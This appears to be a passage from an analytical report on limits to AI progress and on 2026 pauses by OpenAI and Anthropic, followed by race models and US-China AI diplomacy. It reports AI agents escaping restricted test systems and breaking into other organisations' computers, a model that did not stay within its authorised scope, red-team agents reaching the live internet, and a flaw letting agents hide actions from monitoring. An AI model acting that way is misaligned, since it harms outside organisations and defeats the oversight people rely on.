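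Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff estimate, each point added about 9 percent (1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4). Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold increase.

Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is an overestimate. But an average over 16 points can hide recent acceleration, and they think the gain per point is increasing. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster. Some of those gains run out quickly, because a program that already uses half of a chip's potential can at most double in speed.

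The conclusion also depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If the yearly gain is tenfold instead of threefold, the return on research roughly doubles and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below 9 percent. A 1.5-fold gain raises the threshold to about 42 percent. The tenfold estimate does not prove that acceleration has begun, because research effort may also have grown faster than assumed, which would push the threshold back up.

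Other models project faster growth but do not show whether better software is enough. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI fully automates software research and 5 percent of the work in other fields. In this simulation, growth becomes mathematically infinite within six years. But the result includes faster research in other fields and extra income that pays for more research, so it is not a forecast for a fixed number of chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models software progress alone, but leaves the limits on compute for training and experiments to future work.

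### Weeks for a model, years for a factory

Companies can release new models much faster than anyone can build a chip factory or a transmission line. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's o1-mini set a record in September 2024, and o1 beat it 96 days later. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead 104 days after that, and OpenAI's o3 passed it 16 days later. A chip factory takes two to four years to build, and a transmission line in an advanced economy takes four to eight.

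The short intervals make software look more independent of hardware than it is. A company can train several models in the same building, and several companies taking turns setting records will set them faster than any one of them could alone. When chipmakers cut investment, the effect on new models appears only years later.

Cunningham and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much progress software could produce alone. The record on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If training compute stopped growing but efficiency kept tripling, the record would rise by about 7 points a year, half the current rate. With efficiency gains of 1.5-fold it would rise by less than 3 points a year, and with tenfold gains by about 15, close to the current rate. Progress would slow further if the best algorithms need larger training runs to work, though perhaps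 only after researchers had run out of ideas they could test on their existing chips.

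## The slowdowns of 2026: what competitors did when safety and speed conflicted

Chips, electricity and algorithms limit how fast an AI company can go, but in 2026 some companies also chose to stop parts of their work. In the simplest race models, no company should slow down alone, because racing is the best response to whatever a rival does, but OpenAI and Anthropic both did so after AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) got out of restricted test or training systems and, in some cases, broke into other organisations' computers.

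### OpenAI's pauses

After an incident in July, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while smaller ones went ahead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, dates the restart of the large run to 28 August. Six days later the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in its own safety rules.

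A broader pause covered training, testing and tool use by OpenAI's most capable models. It lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. It would therefore have begun on 20 September, the date the Press Trust of India gave for the incident that prompted it. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which is probably a copying error.

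| Company | What stopped | When | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, announced on 31 August | Model releases |
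| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Apparently, service to customers |
| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, as reported on 28 September | Training, from 1 October |

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters. Holding back a model can cost more than pausing its training, because the company has already paid for most of the work and gives up the income. But a model that exceeds its instructions could also harm its customers, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to wait.

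During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it restarted. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company now trains its frontier models without internet access. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, described further weaknesses found in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

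The monitoring OpenAI has added may slow its work more than the pauses did. Help Net Security reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers. With a fixed number of chips, OpenAI can do only about 83 percent (1 ÷ 1.2) as much of that work. Over a year, that is a loss of about two months of monitored work, while the two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. OpenAI has also made short pauses routine. Staff are expected to pause any activity that triggers a serious alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

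### Anthropic's halts and its dropped pledge

Anthropic's halts were narrower. On 31 August it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the next day, according to 9to5Mac.

In April Anthropic declined to release Mythos Preview to the public because of the model's hacking ability, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026). Graylin says OpenAI soon released a public model that matched it. This case fits the race models better than the training pauses do, because one company's restraint kept the capability off the market only briefly.

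Anthropic had also weakened its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported. Armstrong and colleagues had derived nearly the same rule in 2013, since the leader in their model can be only as careful as its lead allows.

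The summer halts seem to have gone beyond what the new policy required. On 7 September Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models were tied at 53 on an index of test results compiled by Artificial Analysis, so Anthropic had no significant lead. A company may evidently stop some of its work without having promised to, but a rival deciding whether to slow down can't rely on that as it could on a firm promise.

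### What rivals did during the pauses

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second pause began, Reuters reported. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before the pause ended, according to 9to5Google. By then Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 58. The launches show that OpenAI stopped while competitors were close enough to overtake it. They do not show that rivals took advantage of the pause, since training a frontier model takes longer than two days.

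Meta also delayed a model, Muse, over safety and security concerns, according to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused after incidents with their own models. The companies slowed down in parallel, with little sign that one did so because another had.

Reciprocal pauses would have been difficult anyway because news of the pause and restart came out late. The September pause became public about five days after it began, and OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. A rival that paused in response and resumed only after that announcement would have stayed paused for three weeks while OpenAI was training. In Fudenberg and Koh's first model, delays like this can make mutual restraint break down.

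### Proposals to slow down together

On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate globally. Employees also called for joint restraint in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier".

Anthropic committed to the first step, admitting evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". OpenAI's promise is the clearest case in 2026 of one company matching another's restraint, but admitting evaluators does not in itself slow development. No similar commitment followed on the second step, which would slow it. Coordinating the pace could also conflict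 with antitrust law, which generally bars competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce.

Evaluators could still make the second step easier if they are free to report when a company stops and restarts, because its rivals would no longer have to wait weeks for an announcement. Evaluators who have to keep what they see secret may make one company safer, but they will not help another decide whether to slow down.

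Zuckerberg implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and gave Meta's own delay as an example of what companies can do alone, ETV Bharat reported. His view matters because other companies would have less reason to slow down if Meta did not. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, sounds more worried. In November he wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a vastly more capable superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

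The White House accord of 29 September has more signatories than Amodei's first step. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that broke its promises would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. The accord sets no limit on speed, so companies can comply and still train as fast as before.

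### Trump's refusal and the US-China dialogue

Trump refused to slow down in September because he believed that the United States was ahead. He told reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and put its lead at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also said that China wanted to stop American progress. Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) reports that two days earlier he had written that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. His two descriptions of China's position are hard to reconcile.

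A country that is behind gains if the leading country slows down, so China gives up little when Xi calls for caution. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, doubts that China would negotiate in good faith. According to Tech Times, he told The Hill that in earlier talks American experts focused on safety while the Chinese focused on export controls. But a self-interested proposal can also be sincere. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, in which case limits might suit both its safety and its competitive interests.

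The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, China confirmed that they would hold a formal dialogue, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. Officials discussed AI again shortly before the September summit in Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The White House then announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

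On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would not require either country to slow down.

The incident channel could still be useful. If an American company's AI agents escaped and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation if they believed it. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's value depends on who staffs it and how much each government prioritises it.

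### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI when they met on 19 November. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". He did not explain what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

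The Chinese government's account is weaker. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more on safety risks and keep AI under human control. It presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement, though it does report an agreement to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship. It does not mention guardrails, chips, the AI dialogue or military AI.

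The White House had published no account of the meeting by 20 November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). It did publish a declaration by Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia, who met the same day. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) lists points on nuclear risks, reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and immunity for state officials, but none on AI.

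China's silence on a subject is weak evidence that nothing was agreed, since its account, as AsiaOne notes, also left out the trade truce, which does exist. Its sentence on AI is more informative, because China addressed the subject and still claimed less than Trump did. Similarly, when the White House announced in September that both countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", China said only that it respected the American wording, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The "minimum guardrails" are therefore better described as an intention that Trump announced than as an agreement that both governments have confirmed.

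It is still a change of tone for Trump, who had told the summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. KJZZ links the timing to technology outages in the United States that had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. If domestic problems did prompt the change, the new tone may not last once they are resolved.

Bessent described a more specific agreement in a television interview. He said both leaders accepted that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This was not in any written statement either, according to VOA. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

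Much depends on how "major" and "involved" are defined. The Pentagon's planned space interceptor, which might have only 90 seconds to act, could count as a minor operation or as one that a human approved in advance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, warned in VOA's report that without clearly defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Those commanders would still be involved in every decision, even if they only approved what the machine recommended.

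Bessent also said the agreement would not affect competition, and that American companies had to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. The new rule on renting chips abroad took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. In 2026 the two governments talked more about AI risks, but neither agreed to develop AI more slowly.

### Why the companies paused

OpenAI stopped its most important work twice within two months, with no agreement and with rivals close behind. This disproves the claim that no competitor will ever slow down alone, but that claim is not part of the more sophisticated race models, including those of Armstrong and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh.

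A sceptic can answer that the companies were mostly protecting themselves. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, The Straits Times reports, and any that suffered damage might sue. In September a senator opened an inquiry into the company, Axios reported, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry. Agents that can escape also threaten the company's own systems. Even a company that cared only about winning might stop to repair those systems, much as a manufacturer would stop a faulty production line.

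This explanation fits the training pauses well, since they followed incidents and ended once OpenAI had made repairs. It is less convincing for Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave up sales by withholding that model because of what its users might do to others, though the company also had an interest in avoiding blame for a disaster. The race models predict that developers will take too little care when the harm falls mainly on outsiders, and there were few such cases in 2026.

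The chip shortage may also have made short pauses cheaper, though that doesn't explain why OpenAI wanted to pause. A company that stops training can use some of its chips to serve customers, and its rivals can't quickly buy more chips to take advantage of the pause. Even if the chips stand idle, the direct cost is modest. At the 1 GW site in the earlier example, where chips lose $4 billion in value a year, 11 idle days cost about $120 million. OpenAI did report "significant costs and delays" from its new security standards, but it had an interest in presenting its caution as a sacrifice.

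A long pause would still set a company back against its competitors. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. If an American company stopped for seven months while Chinese companies kept their pace, it could lose its whole lead over them, and its American rivals would have passed it well before then. OpenAI's two training pauses together lasted about an eighth as long.
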